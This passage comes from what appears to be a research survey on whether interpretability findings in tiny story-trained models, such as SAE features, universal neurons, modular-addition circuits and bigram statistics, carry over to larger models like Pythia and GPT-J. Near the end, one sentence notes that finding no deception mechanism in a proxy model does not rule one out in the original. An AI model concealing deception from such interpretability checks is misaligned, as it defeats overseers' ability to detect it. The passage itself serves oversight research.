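and checks whether the two models rank these distances in the same order. Suppose both models have features for "Monday", "Tuesday" and "angry". In model A, the distances are 2 (Monday to Tuesday), 5 (Monday to angry) and 6 (Tuesday to angry). In model B, they are 2, 9 and 8. Both models put the two days closest together but disagree about the order of the other two distances, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. The widths of the models don't matter, because only the distances enter the comparison.

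The other measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), is more lenient. Put the paired features of model A in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their partners in the same rows of a matrix $Y$. SVCCA first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation. It then looks for weights $a$ and $b$ that make

$$\text{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

as large as possible, repeats this for further directions, and averages the highest correlations. It allows one model's arrangement to be a stretched version of the other's, which would change the ranking of distances and lower the RSA score.

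SVCCA can find some similarity even between unrelated sets, especially small ones, so Lan and colleagues also score random pairings of the same features.

### Scores for Pythia, Gemma and Llama

Lan and colleagues made the comparison closest to this topic, between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 32,768 features per layer and about 30,000 tokens of web text. Nearly every pair of layers was more similar than expected by chance, except those involving the first layer of either model. The middle layers were the most alike, with layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model closest to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one.

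They also compared groups of features about one subject. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in Pythia, and for one in two generations of Google's Gemma models with 2 billion parameters each:

| Subject | Pythia-70M and 160M | Random pairing | Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
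| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All of these differences from random pairing are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma. But the groups are small. Pythia's emotion score, the highest in the table, comes from 24 features.

Lan and colleagues compared models with a larger difference in size, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The best pair of layers they reported had an SVCCA score of 0.70 but an RSA score of only 0.195, while random pairings scored about 0.009 and 0.0004. So the two models' features correspond fairly well if one feature space can be stretched to fit the other, but the models are only weakly similar in which features are close together.

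These scores cover a minority of the features, because Lan and colleagues drop pairs in which several features share one partner, pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs with no word in common among their five most active tokens. About 20% of pairs usually remain. Excluding punctuation makes sense because a feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be about names, while one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may be about food. But the filters favour features tied to particular words, and they affect the scores a lot. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the pairs with shared partners raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

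A control experiment suggests that the similarity isn't just a by-product of the text. Lan and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights in its layers. The SAE's features had very low similarity to those of the real model, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. However, the SAEs for this control had much less training than those in the main comparison, and even when SAEs of that quality were trained on normal models, only 2–4% of pairs passed.

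### The story model in the study

Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million parameters, using different random starting points, and compared the two dictionaries. After they filtered out full stops and padding, 13,073 of the 16,384 features had a match in the other dictionary, and the SVCCA score was 0.94. They did not compare the TinyStories model with another model.

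The same test on Pythia-70M averaged only 0.376 for SAEs on the same layer. The two experiments used roughly the same number of tokens to train each SAE, so the difference may mean a story model's features are easier to recover consistently. But the Pythia dictionaries were twice as large, the SAEs were of a different type, the filters were stricter and the model had more layers. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

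The Pythia result also makes low scores between models hard to interpret. If two dictionaries from one model agree only this much, two different models could represent the same things and still get a low score. Anyone comparing a story model with Pythia should therefore also compare two dictionaries from each model to see how high a score is realistic.

### Universal neurons

SAEs add their own errors, so it is useful to know how many individual neurons recur. Gurnee and colleagues tested five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points, and also tested Pythia-160M. These comparisons are about the most favourable case for finding matches, since copies of the same model share their size, architecture and training text.

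They ran 100 million tokens through the models and found each neuron's best match in each of the other copies. Some matches will look good simply because neurons in a layer carry overlapping information. To correct for this, they subtracted the best match among random mixtures of a layer's neurons:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \tilde r_{ij}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other copies, $r$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\tilde r$ the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and the best mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this exceeds 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

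Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't explain the difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, because both have 12 layers of width 768.

Many of the universal neurons respond to a single word, like the token detectors in OPT. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the position in the text, negation, plurals, or places in one region, such as Canada or Japan. A story model could plausibly have neurons for negation and plurals, but a neuron for places in Canada would be of little use for predicting the text of its stories.

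*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) finds that universal neurons appear early in training in five GPT-2 models, and that over 80% remain universal at later stages. Ablating these neurons significantly increases the loss, and ablating those in the first layer has especially large effects on the predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output, which doesn't require matching them one to one. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. At the very end, neurons that lower such scores become much more common. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The analysis uses only the weights, so researchers could repeat it on a TinyStories model without running any text.

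Another neuron in GPT-2 medium controls the model's confidence in its predictions. It adds a large vector in a direction that barely affects the unembedding table's output. The model's last normalising step then scales down the whole activation vector, including the parts that determine the token scores. If this halves a score difference of 2 between two tokens, their probability ratio falls from about 7.4 to 2.7, but their order stays the same. When Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to higher values, the probabilities became more even and the ranking of the correct token barely changed. This mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the text, so it would be worth looking for in story models, though TinyModel couldn't have it because it has no normalising steps.

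### Reading the topic of a story

Finke and colleagues compared story models of different sizes by training probes on them. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a label from a model's activations. Theirs predict the theme, topic, style and narrative device in the SimpleStories prompts. For a story of $T$ tokens with activations $a_t$, the probe first computes

$$\bar a=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t\cdot p)\,a_t,$$

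where training sets the vector $p$, which decides how much each token counts. A linear classifier then predicts the label from $\bar a$. Finke and colleagues trained the probes on about 260,000 stories, for models from 1.25 to 35 million parameters.

The probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 30-million-parameter model. The smallest model often reached only half of the best accuracy. In the two largest models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers than at its peak, which suggests that later layers combine information from the individual words. In every model except the smallest, the probes predicted the labels much better than GPT-4o-mini did. But the probes learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-4o-mini had only a list of possible answers, so this doesn't mean that the story models understand the stories better.

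Finke and colleagues also tested how well probes work without a trained model. When they reset all the weights in the 35M model to random values, the probes still reached about 40% of their normal accuracy. This is unsurprising because a story about pirates will contain words like "ship", and even random weights preserve some information about which words occurred. When they disabled only the attention, the probes kept 50–80% of their normal accuracy.

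The smallest model's 50% is not far above the 40% for random weights, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 35M model is four times as wide, which gives its probe four times as many inputs. Each size would need its own random control to separate this advantage from what the model has learned.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label in a form the classifier can extract, but the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers could remove the direction for pirates and see whether "ship" becomes less likely while unrelated predictions stay the same. Probes also don't show that two models represent a topic in the same way, since each model gets its own probe.

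### Different vocabularies and different subjects

None of these comparisons pairs a story model with a larger model trained on ordinary text. One obstacle is that matching features by activity requires both models to process the same tokens, and the TinyStories models and Pythia use different tokenizers. The smallest GPT-Neo model, with about 125 million parameters, would be easier to compare because it was trained on ordinary text (the Pile) and has the same architecture and tokenizer as the TinyStories models.

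Features in SimpleStories models are harder to match because the models' small vocabulary splits more words into pieces. A feature for "decorations" might become active only on the word's second piece. Researchers could compare the highest activity within each word, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides it. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone, but got good results only in some cases.

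Differences in subject matter are a deeper problem. Suppose Pythia has a feature for legal citations. The feature is never active on children's stories, so its correlation with any other feature is undefined there (the formula gives zero divided by zero). It is active on court judgments, but the story model was not trained on such text. One of the story model's features, perhaps one for numbers, will still have the highest correlation with it, and a matching program without a minimum threshold would report the two as a match.

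The share of features that match depends on which model's total is used. If a story model has 1,000 features, Pythia has 10,000, and 600 pairs match (invented numbers), then 60% of the story model's features recur in Pythia, but only 6% of Pythia's features occur in the story model. The first percentage matters for whether findings about a story model carry over, and the second for how much of Pythia a story model can help explain.

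Features in two models can match perfectly on stories and still differ on other text. A story model may have a feature for the animal in "The mouse ran under the bed". Pythia could have a similar feature for the animal, or a broader one that also responds to computer mice. Either would respond the same way to children's stories, so researchers would also have to run Pythia on ordinary text to find out which it has.

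## When does simplified training data produce a mechanism that larger models lack?

Training keeps whatever lowers the loss on the training text, so a mechanism in a story model may exist only because of some peculiarity of the stories, such as a stock opening. A network with a single task can also devote all its weights to an elegant solution that a network with thousands of other tasks has no room for or does not need. In both cases, researchers could spend months studying a mechanism that has no counterpart in larger models such as Pythia.

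Attributing a mechanism to simplified training data requires a comparison showing that the data caused it and a search for the same mechanism in larger models, but few studies provide both.

### Stock phrases

Stock phrases such as "once upon a time", which appears in 59% of TinyStories, affect a model's weights. Finke and colleagues compared the bigrams in their two one-layer bilinear models with 8 million parameters, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories. Each model's weights give a table of about 10 million entries, one for each pair of current token and possible next token. Most entries follow a bell curve and probably mean little. The researchers examined the 10,000 strongest outliers.

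In the TinyStories model, the strongest bigram leads from the start-of-text marker to "once". "Once upon" ranks about 70th, and "ran to" and "decided to" are also in the top 100. In the SimpleStories model, the strongest bigram joins the two pieces of "anxiety", and all the other examples that Finke and colleagues give from its top 100 also join pieces of a word, except "want to". Across all the outliers, whole-word bigrams are more common in the TinyStories model.

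Between 6% and 10% of the TinyStories outliers involve stray characters, such as a euro sign followed by a quotation mark. These characters probably come from an encoding error, because a program that misreads a curly quotation mark often displays three odd characters, including a euro sign. The model learned to predict these sequences because they were in its training data, although they have nothing to do with English.

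The two models share an architecture, so the difference in their weights most likely comes from the stories. However, the researchers compared only one model per dataset and didn't ablate any of the bigrams. A large entry in the table also doesn't mean the model uses the bigram often. The start-of-text marker occurs once per story, and the average TinyStory has about 175 words, so the strongest bigram in the table helps predict less than 1% of the tokens.

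Finke and colleagues didn't look for these bigrams in larger models, but a simple calculation suggests that training on the Pile should remove a rule that gives "once" a probability of 59% at the start of every text. All other openings would share the remaining 41%, which adds at least $-\ln 0.41\approx 0.89$ to the loss on the first token of any text that begins differently. Nearly every text in the Pile does, since it includes code, emails and academic papers.

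The bigram from "once" to "upon" is more likely to carry over to larger models, because people write "once upon a time" too. The stray characters could also have an equivalent in a larger model, since web pages contain the same encoding errors. Chang and Bergen's experiments on Pythia suggest that larger models also make bigram predictions. Larger models probably have the same type of mechanism, but with a different list of bigrams and different relative strengths.

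Someone who finds a mechanism in a TinyStories model can test whether it depends on stock phrases by looking for it in a SimpleStories model, which takes little compute. The test is limited because SimpleStories is also formulaic. Finke and colleagues listed the hundred most common six-word grammatical patterns in each dataset, such as the one in "a small bird on the grass". Every story in TinyStories and 88.9% of those in SimpleStories contained at least one pattern from their own dataset's list. The phrase "From that day on" appears in 9.7% of TinyStories and 4.3% of SimpleStories, so a mechanism for completing it could appear in both models and still exist because the language models that wrote the stories used the phrase so often.

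### An exact algorithm for a single task

Modular addition is an extreme case of simplified training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network has a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. There are only 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on the same 30% of them 40,000 times.

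The network uses what Zhong and colleagues later called the Clock: it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this on five circles at once, and on each circle it goes a different number of times around as it counts from 0 to 112. With equal weight for each circle, a candidate answer $c$ to the problem $a+b$ gets the score

$$Q_c=\sum_{k}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}.$$

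Each cosine is 1 for the correct answer, so the total is 5. The reason for using several circles becomes clear from the scores of wrong answers:

| | Correct answer | Wrong by 1 | Wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the circle with $k=14$ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| All five circles | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With one circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 is almost impossible to tell from the correct one, because $14\times 8=112$ steps lead almost back to the starting point. The other circles separate the two answers clearly.

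Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. When they removed all frequencies except the five it describes from the network's output, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed frequencies had only added noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP that carry those five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. The account is an unusually complete explanation of a network that was not designed to be readable.

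The training conditions probably matter as much as the task. The network first memorised the training problems and got almost all others wrong. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes over the data, the circular mechanism formed alongside the memorised answers, but performance on new problems barely changed. The network then lost its memorised answers and began to solve new problems, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to cause this change because the circular mechanism needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never solved new problems. With more training problems, it learned to solve new ones without the delay.

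Other small networks learn similar solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how such frequencies emerge in two-layer networks without attention. The frequencies therefore seem to come more from the task than from the transformer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, describes the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, as specific to modular addition. If that is literally true, there is reason to doubt that a language model would have the same mechanism.

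Yet even networks trained on nothing else don't all learn it. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The shares were 10%, 12% and 6% for transformers with two, three and four layers. These figures may understate how common circles are, because the researchers set a strict threshold and weakened the attention in many of the networks. But they suggest that a few extra layers make the clean solution less likely, and all the larger models in these comparisons have many more than four layers.

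Among the networks that did use circles, the balance between attention and the rest of the network influenced which algorithm they learned. Zhong and colleagues varied this balance by mixing the normal attention weights with constant ones in different proportions. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' positions. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. If width can change which algorithm a small network learns, there is little reason to expect a network thirty times as wide to learn the same one.

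*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are two separate algorithms that networks learn. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each, it finds that the inputs to the neurons have nearly the same arrangement, a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Much of this analysis assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of one wave for each number, which holds well but not perfectly in the first layer. If the conclusion is right, researchers who find "the Clock" in a large model have matched that model to an algorithm that small networks don't use.

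### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn ordinary addition, but they don't normally learn modular addition as a separate task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models trained on natural text add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) answered 80.5% of the problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

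In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers vary partly in a straight line, as the numbers get larger, and partly in cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore describe a number $a$ by nine values: $a$ itself, and the pair

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

for each of the periods $T=2,5,10$ and $100$. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, and they use the same name for the version with four circles.

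Each circle carries different information. In $27+48=75$, the circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, the one with period 10 shows that it ends in 5, and the one with period 100 shows that its last two digits are 75. Ordinary addition also needs the line, because 25 and 125 are in the same place on all four circles. The periods reflect the decimal system and the difference between odd and even numbers, whereas the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have no such meaning.

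To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with either the true activation for the right number or an approximation of it. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Each approximation uses nine values, except for the circles without the line, which use eight. One of the approximations, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions in which the activations vary most and assumes nothing about their shape.

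| Problem | True activation | Helix | Circles without the line | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a\div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the true activation and does better than PCA. Two further results support its role in addition. Removing the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. For multiplication and division, the helix does worse than PCA, so the model must represent numbers in other ways too.

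Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn the sum helix into an answer. All three models have a helix for the sum at the last token, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock.

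That last step is weaker than the rest. The Pizza also produces a circle for the sum, except that the points move towards its centre when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Both algorithms would therefore produce a helix for the sum, and a model could also build one from many separate rules. Researchers could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza by checking whether the points move towards the centre in this way in the large models.

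### Or a bag of heuristics?

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and examined Llama-3-8B in the most detail. They argue that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

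The rules are in the MLP neurons. One neuron, for example, is active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No rule of this kind can answer a problem alone, but several together can. For $226-68=158$, suppose that four neurons each add one point to the answers they favour. The range from 150 to 180 is the real example, and the other three rules are invented:

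| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for accurate arithmetic. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with the problems expected under that rule.

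They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of important neurons chosen at random. So they could use the rules to identify which neurons matter for a problem before seeing the model's answer, which was not possible with Nguyen's N-gram rules.

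The account has gaps, since some neurons fail to respond to problems that their rule covers. When the model answered wrongly, the associated neurons gave the correct answer less support, although there were slightly more of them than for right answers. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons' activity, so the categories partly reflect which patterns people find easy to recognise.

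The rules also developed differently during training from the small network's mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. At each snapshot, the rules that would last until the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the circles replaced memorised answers, but there was no sign that the rules in Pythia-6.9B replaced an earlier mechanism. However, the model could already add at step 23,000, so these snapshots would not show a brief period of memorisation before then.

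### Are the two accounts compatible?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. They disagree partly because they looked at different parts of the same computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe the activations that pass between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read and change those activations.

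A single neuron can also fit both descriptions. One of the rules on Nikankin and colleagues' list is "the first number is even", which is the same as a wave with period 2. A neuron tuned to answers ending in 8 could implement an independent rule, or it could be one of many neurons that together carry out a rotation with period 10. In either case, disabling it would do the most damage to problems with such answers, so the ablations by type of rule don't show which description is right. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

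Rules about ranges are harder to fit into the Clock because they depend on the size of a number, which modular addition ignores. In arithmetic modulo 113, for example, the number after 112 is 0. The larger models need size for ordinary sums and for the other three operations, so it isn't surprising that they have range rules the small network lacks.

Comparing the small network with the large models at several levels of detail gives a mixed result:

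| What might recur | Evidence from the large models |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Partial: they do ordinary addition, which has no remainder step |
| Feature | Good: they represent numbers on circles, though with decimal periods and an added line |
| Type of component | Partial: attention brings the numbers together and MLPs do most of the combining, while in the small network both take part in the multiplication |
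| Algorithm | Disputed: a rotation, a large set of rules, or some of each |
| Causal role | Good for addition: removing the helix does about as much damage as removing the whole activation |

Training on one exact task therefore produced a cleaner and narrower version of a mechanism that large models partly share. It is too strong to say that large models lack the circles, but they may lack the small network's whole algorithm. The LessWrong thread suggested that transformers consist of heuristics except where a task has a simple exact algorithm. Addition has such an algorithm, but it's still unclear whether large models use it.

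None of these models was trained on stories. Children's stories rarely contain sums, and a tiny story model probably has neither the circles nor the rules. The results matter for story models only as a warning about narrow training data, and stories are far more varied than a table of 12,769 sums.

### Too few tasks

Simplified data can also contain too few tasks, or tasks that are too similar. A small example shows why this might change the mechanism. Suppose that each training sequence gives some examples of a rule $y=wx$, with random noise added to $y$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The slope $w$ stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences. If training uses only a fixed list of slopes, all equally often, the best estimate of the slope is

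$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_w w\,p(\text{examples}\mid w)}{\sum_w p(\text{examples}\mid w)},$$

where the sums run over that list.

Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model is given the example $x=1$, $y=5$. The formula gives a slope of 2.995. More examples with a true slope of 5 would bring the estimate closer to 3 but never above it, because the formula averages the slopes in the list. If the model had instead learned to fit a line to the examples, its estimate would approach 5. Using the list is more accurate on the training data, so training doesn't favor the more general method.

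With thousands of different slopes, the two methods make nearly the same predictions on the training data, and storing the list takes up so much of the network that fitting a line uses less capacity. This suggests the outcome depends on the size of the model as well as the number of tasks, since a larger network can store a longer list. A small model could therefore learn a general method that a larger one doesn't need, which is the reverse of the usual worry about small models.

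The calculation shows what training rewards, but not what a network will learn or how many tasks it needs before it switches mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues' experiment is evidence that a similar competition occurs in a real network. Their network memorised answers first, and the general mechanism took over only when training penalised large weights. But it was a toy model trained on the same few thousand algorithmic problems tens of thousands of times, whereas Pythia was trained on most of its text once or twice.

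In-context learning may depend on how the training data is arranged as well as on how many tasks it contains. Characters and objects recur in stories, which should favour both in-context learning and induction heads. If story-trained models are a poor guide to in-context learning in larger models, the more likely reason is that stories contain few kinds of task: a child wants something, loses something or learns a lesson. Pythia's training text also includes tables, translations, lists of questions and computer code, which each give a model other patterns to pick up from its context.

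### Learning from examples by gradient descent

The line-fitting task is also the natural setting for the idea that a transformer can learn in context by carrying out gradient descent while it reads a prompt. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. According to this idea, attention can have the same effect on a prediction without changing the transformer's own weights.

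For a linear rule, this takes only a few lines of algebra. Start with $w=0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error $\frac12\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2$ on the examples. The new weights are $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention head can compute this sum if its query is $x$, its keys are the $x_i$ and its values are the $y_i$. With the examples $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$ and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for $x=4$ is $0.2\,(3\times4+6\times8)=12$, which is correct for a slope of 3.

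The match depends on several simplifications. The head's attention weights must equal the products $x_i\cdot x$, which can be negative and add up to any number, whereas attention weights in the models discussed here are positive and add up to one. Each $x_i$ must also be available at the same position as its $y_i$, and the examples must follow a linear rule. Few passages of ordinary text meet all these conditions, and a paragraph from a synthetic story, such as one about Lily and her dog, meets none of them.

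Researchers can also test the formula in larger models by shuffling the examples. Because the formula is a sum over the examples, their order should not affect the answer. If shuffling changes a language model's answer, this form of gradient descent can't be the whole explanation, although a version that takes one step per example could still fit. Induction heads are a rival explanation for many prompts, and Olsson and colleagues have shown by ablation that these heads contribute to in-context learning in small models.

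The algebra proves that attention can imitate gradient descent in an idealised case, but not that a language model does so. If someone finds this mechanism in a small network trained on lines, it is still only a hypothesis about Pythia, like the Clock.

### Preparing for later tokens

A model's computation at one token can help it predict much later tokens, because later positions can attend to the results. Training lowers the loss over the whole text, not just on the next token, so it reinforces this kind of computation. A model could therefore use some of its capacity at the current token to compute information that it will need only later.

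Preparing information for a later token makes the current prediction worse if the same neurons could have helped with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing raises the loss at the current token by 0.02 and lowers the loss at a later token by 0.5 if the information turns out to be useful. In a synthetic task where it's always useful, preparing lowers the total loss by 0.48 each time. If it's useful only once in a hundred times, the average reduction at the later token is $0.5/100=0.005$, which is less than the 0.02 increase, so training should discourage preparing.

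Synthetic tasks can easily make preparation worthwhile, for example by giving a number early in each sequence and requiring a difficult function of it at the end. In ordinary text, it's harder to predict what will be needed, although rhyming verse is an exception. Information that helps predict the next word is also often useful later. A model that identifies "she" as Lily to predict the next verb can reuse that information three sentences later without having prepared for it.

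To establish that the synthetic task's mechanism recurs in a larger model, one would therefore have to show both that early activations contain information about later words and that the model gives up some accuracy on the next token to get that information. Size could matter too, because a larger model has more spare capacity and would lose less accuracy by preparing for later words. In that case, preparation might be common in synthetic tasks, rare in small models trained on natural text, and common again in large ones.

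### The case for simple data

Despite these concerns, simplified data makes explanations easier to test. In a controlled task, researchers can change one property of the data at a time and check their explanation against a known answer, whereas in ordinary text many mechanisms operate at once and nobody knows the right description of any of them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* notes that mathematical tasks allow exact formulas, and it uses its own formulas to predict the shape of the representations before examining hundreds of networks.

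Work on modular addition shows that a mechanism found in a small network can help researchers study larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues found in a small network, as a guide to what GPT-J might be doing. Even if their conclusion about the algorithm is wrong, the helix is still a discovery about how models with billions of parameters represent numbers. Researchers studying attention sinks also worked out a mechanism in a toy task first, then tested predictions about it in large models.

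A hypothesis from a toy model can also mislead researchers by making a poor explanation seem familiar. If they expect circles, they will look for them, and a helix built from four circles and a line is flexible enough to fit many patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark guarded against this by comparing the helix with other approximations and by shuffling the numbers.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss a similar problem with proxy models, which are more interpretable networks that stand in for the one under study. Their discussion is mainly about sparse autoencoders and related tools. A proxy can give the same output as the original through different computations, so it may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. The original may also contain mechanisms that the proxy lacks, which matters more for safety because finding no mechanism for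 deception in the proxy doesn't show that the original has none. One remedy they suggest is to exchange activations that should mean the same thing and check that the result changes as predicted.

The problem is worse for story models. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations of the model it stands in for, but a story model is trained without Pythia's activations or outputs. The only thing in its training that would lead it to share Pythia's mechanisms is whatever its stories have in common with Pythia's training text.

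### Which conditions have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for repeated phrases. Finke and colleagues changed the stories but kept the architecture the same, and found different bigrams in the weights. It is fairly safe to infer from larger models' training data that they lack a strong rule for predicting "once" at the start of a text, and running a few prompts through Pythia would test this.

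Evidence suggests that training on a single exact task can produce a mechanism much cleaner than any yet found in a large model, though some of its features also appear in large models. The dispute over the algorithm will probably continue until someone tests the rotation explanation against the separate-rules explanation on the same neurons.

The other three conditions are still conjectures for story models. Too few tasks, linear examples and predictable later needs can each favor a different mechanism, but the calculations above don't show that story models have such a mechanism or that Pythia lacks it. Of the three, too few tasks seems the most likely to affect story models, because their training text repeats a small number of situations. Researchers could test this by training models of the same size on 5, 15 and all of the roughly 50 topics in SimpleStories, using the same number of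 stories each time, and comparing how well the models learn a new pattern from context.

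## Which mechanisms of larger models do tiny ones lack?

A tiny story model can lack a mechanism because the network is too small or too shallow for it, or because the mechanism doesn't help predict the stories. A one-layer model can't have an ordinary induction head, whatever its training text, because that mechanism needs two layers. A model trained only on children's stories has no SQL to learn from, however large it is. Researchers can keep the small model and change its training text if the text is the reason, but they need a larger model if size is the reason.

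The two-by-two design for separating size from data applies here too. The informative models are a larger one trained on the same stories and a tiny one trained on richer text:

| Larger model trained on stories | Tiny model trained on richer text | Likely reason for the absence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the mechanism | Lacks it | Size |
| Lacks it | Has it | Text |
| Has it | Has it | Either change is enough |
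| Lacks it | Lacks it | Both together, or something else, such as too little training |

Richer text also gives a tiny model more to learn, which may use up the capacity it needs for a particular mechanism. A model that fails to learn a mechanism from the Pile might still learn it from stories with a few suitable examples added. In a similar experiment, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer story model on database queries. The model learned to write most of them correctly, so it hadn't been too small to learn the task.

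### Ordinary text with a child's vocabulary

In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models lack certain abilities only because ordinary language is too complex for them. From a large corpus of books and web pages, they kept passages made up almost entirely of 21,036 words that occur in transcripts of speech to children. They trained models with 1 to 165 million parameters on these passages and other models on unfiltered text from the same corpus. The filtered passages are natural text rather than synthetic stories.

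The 165-million-parameter model averaged 64% correct across eight tests that used the same vocabulary. Pythia-1B averaged 62%, Pythia-160M averaged 54%, and guessing would give 45%. The lead over Pythia-1B comes entirely from one test, on whether one sentence follows from another. Without it, the averages are 62% for the small model and 63% for Pythia-1B. That is still a good result for a model a sixth of the size, and it suggests that simpler language frees up capacity.

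These questions came without worked examples. Muckatira and colleagues also put one to four examples in the prompt, to see whether the models could learn from them. The average accuracy on seven of the tests was:
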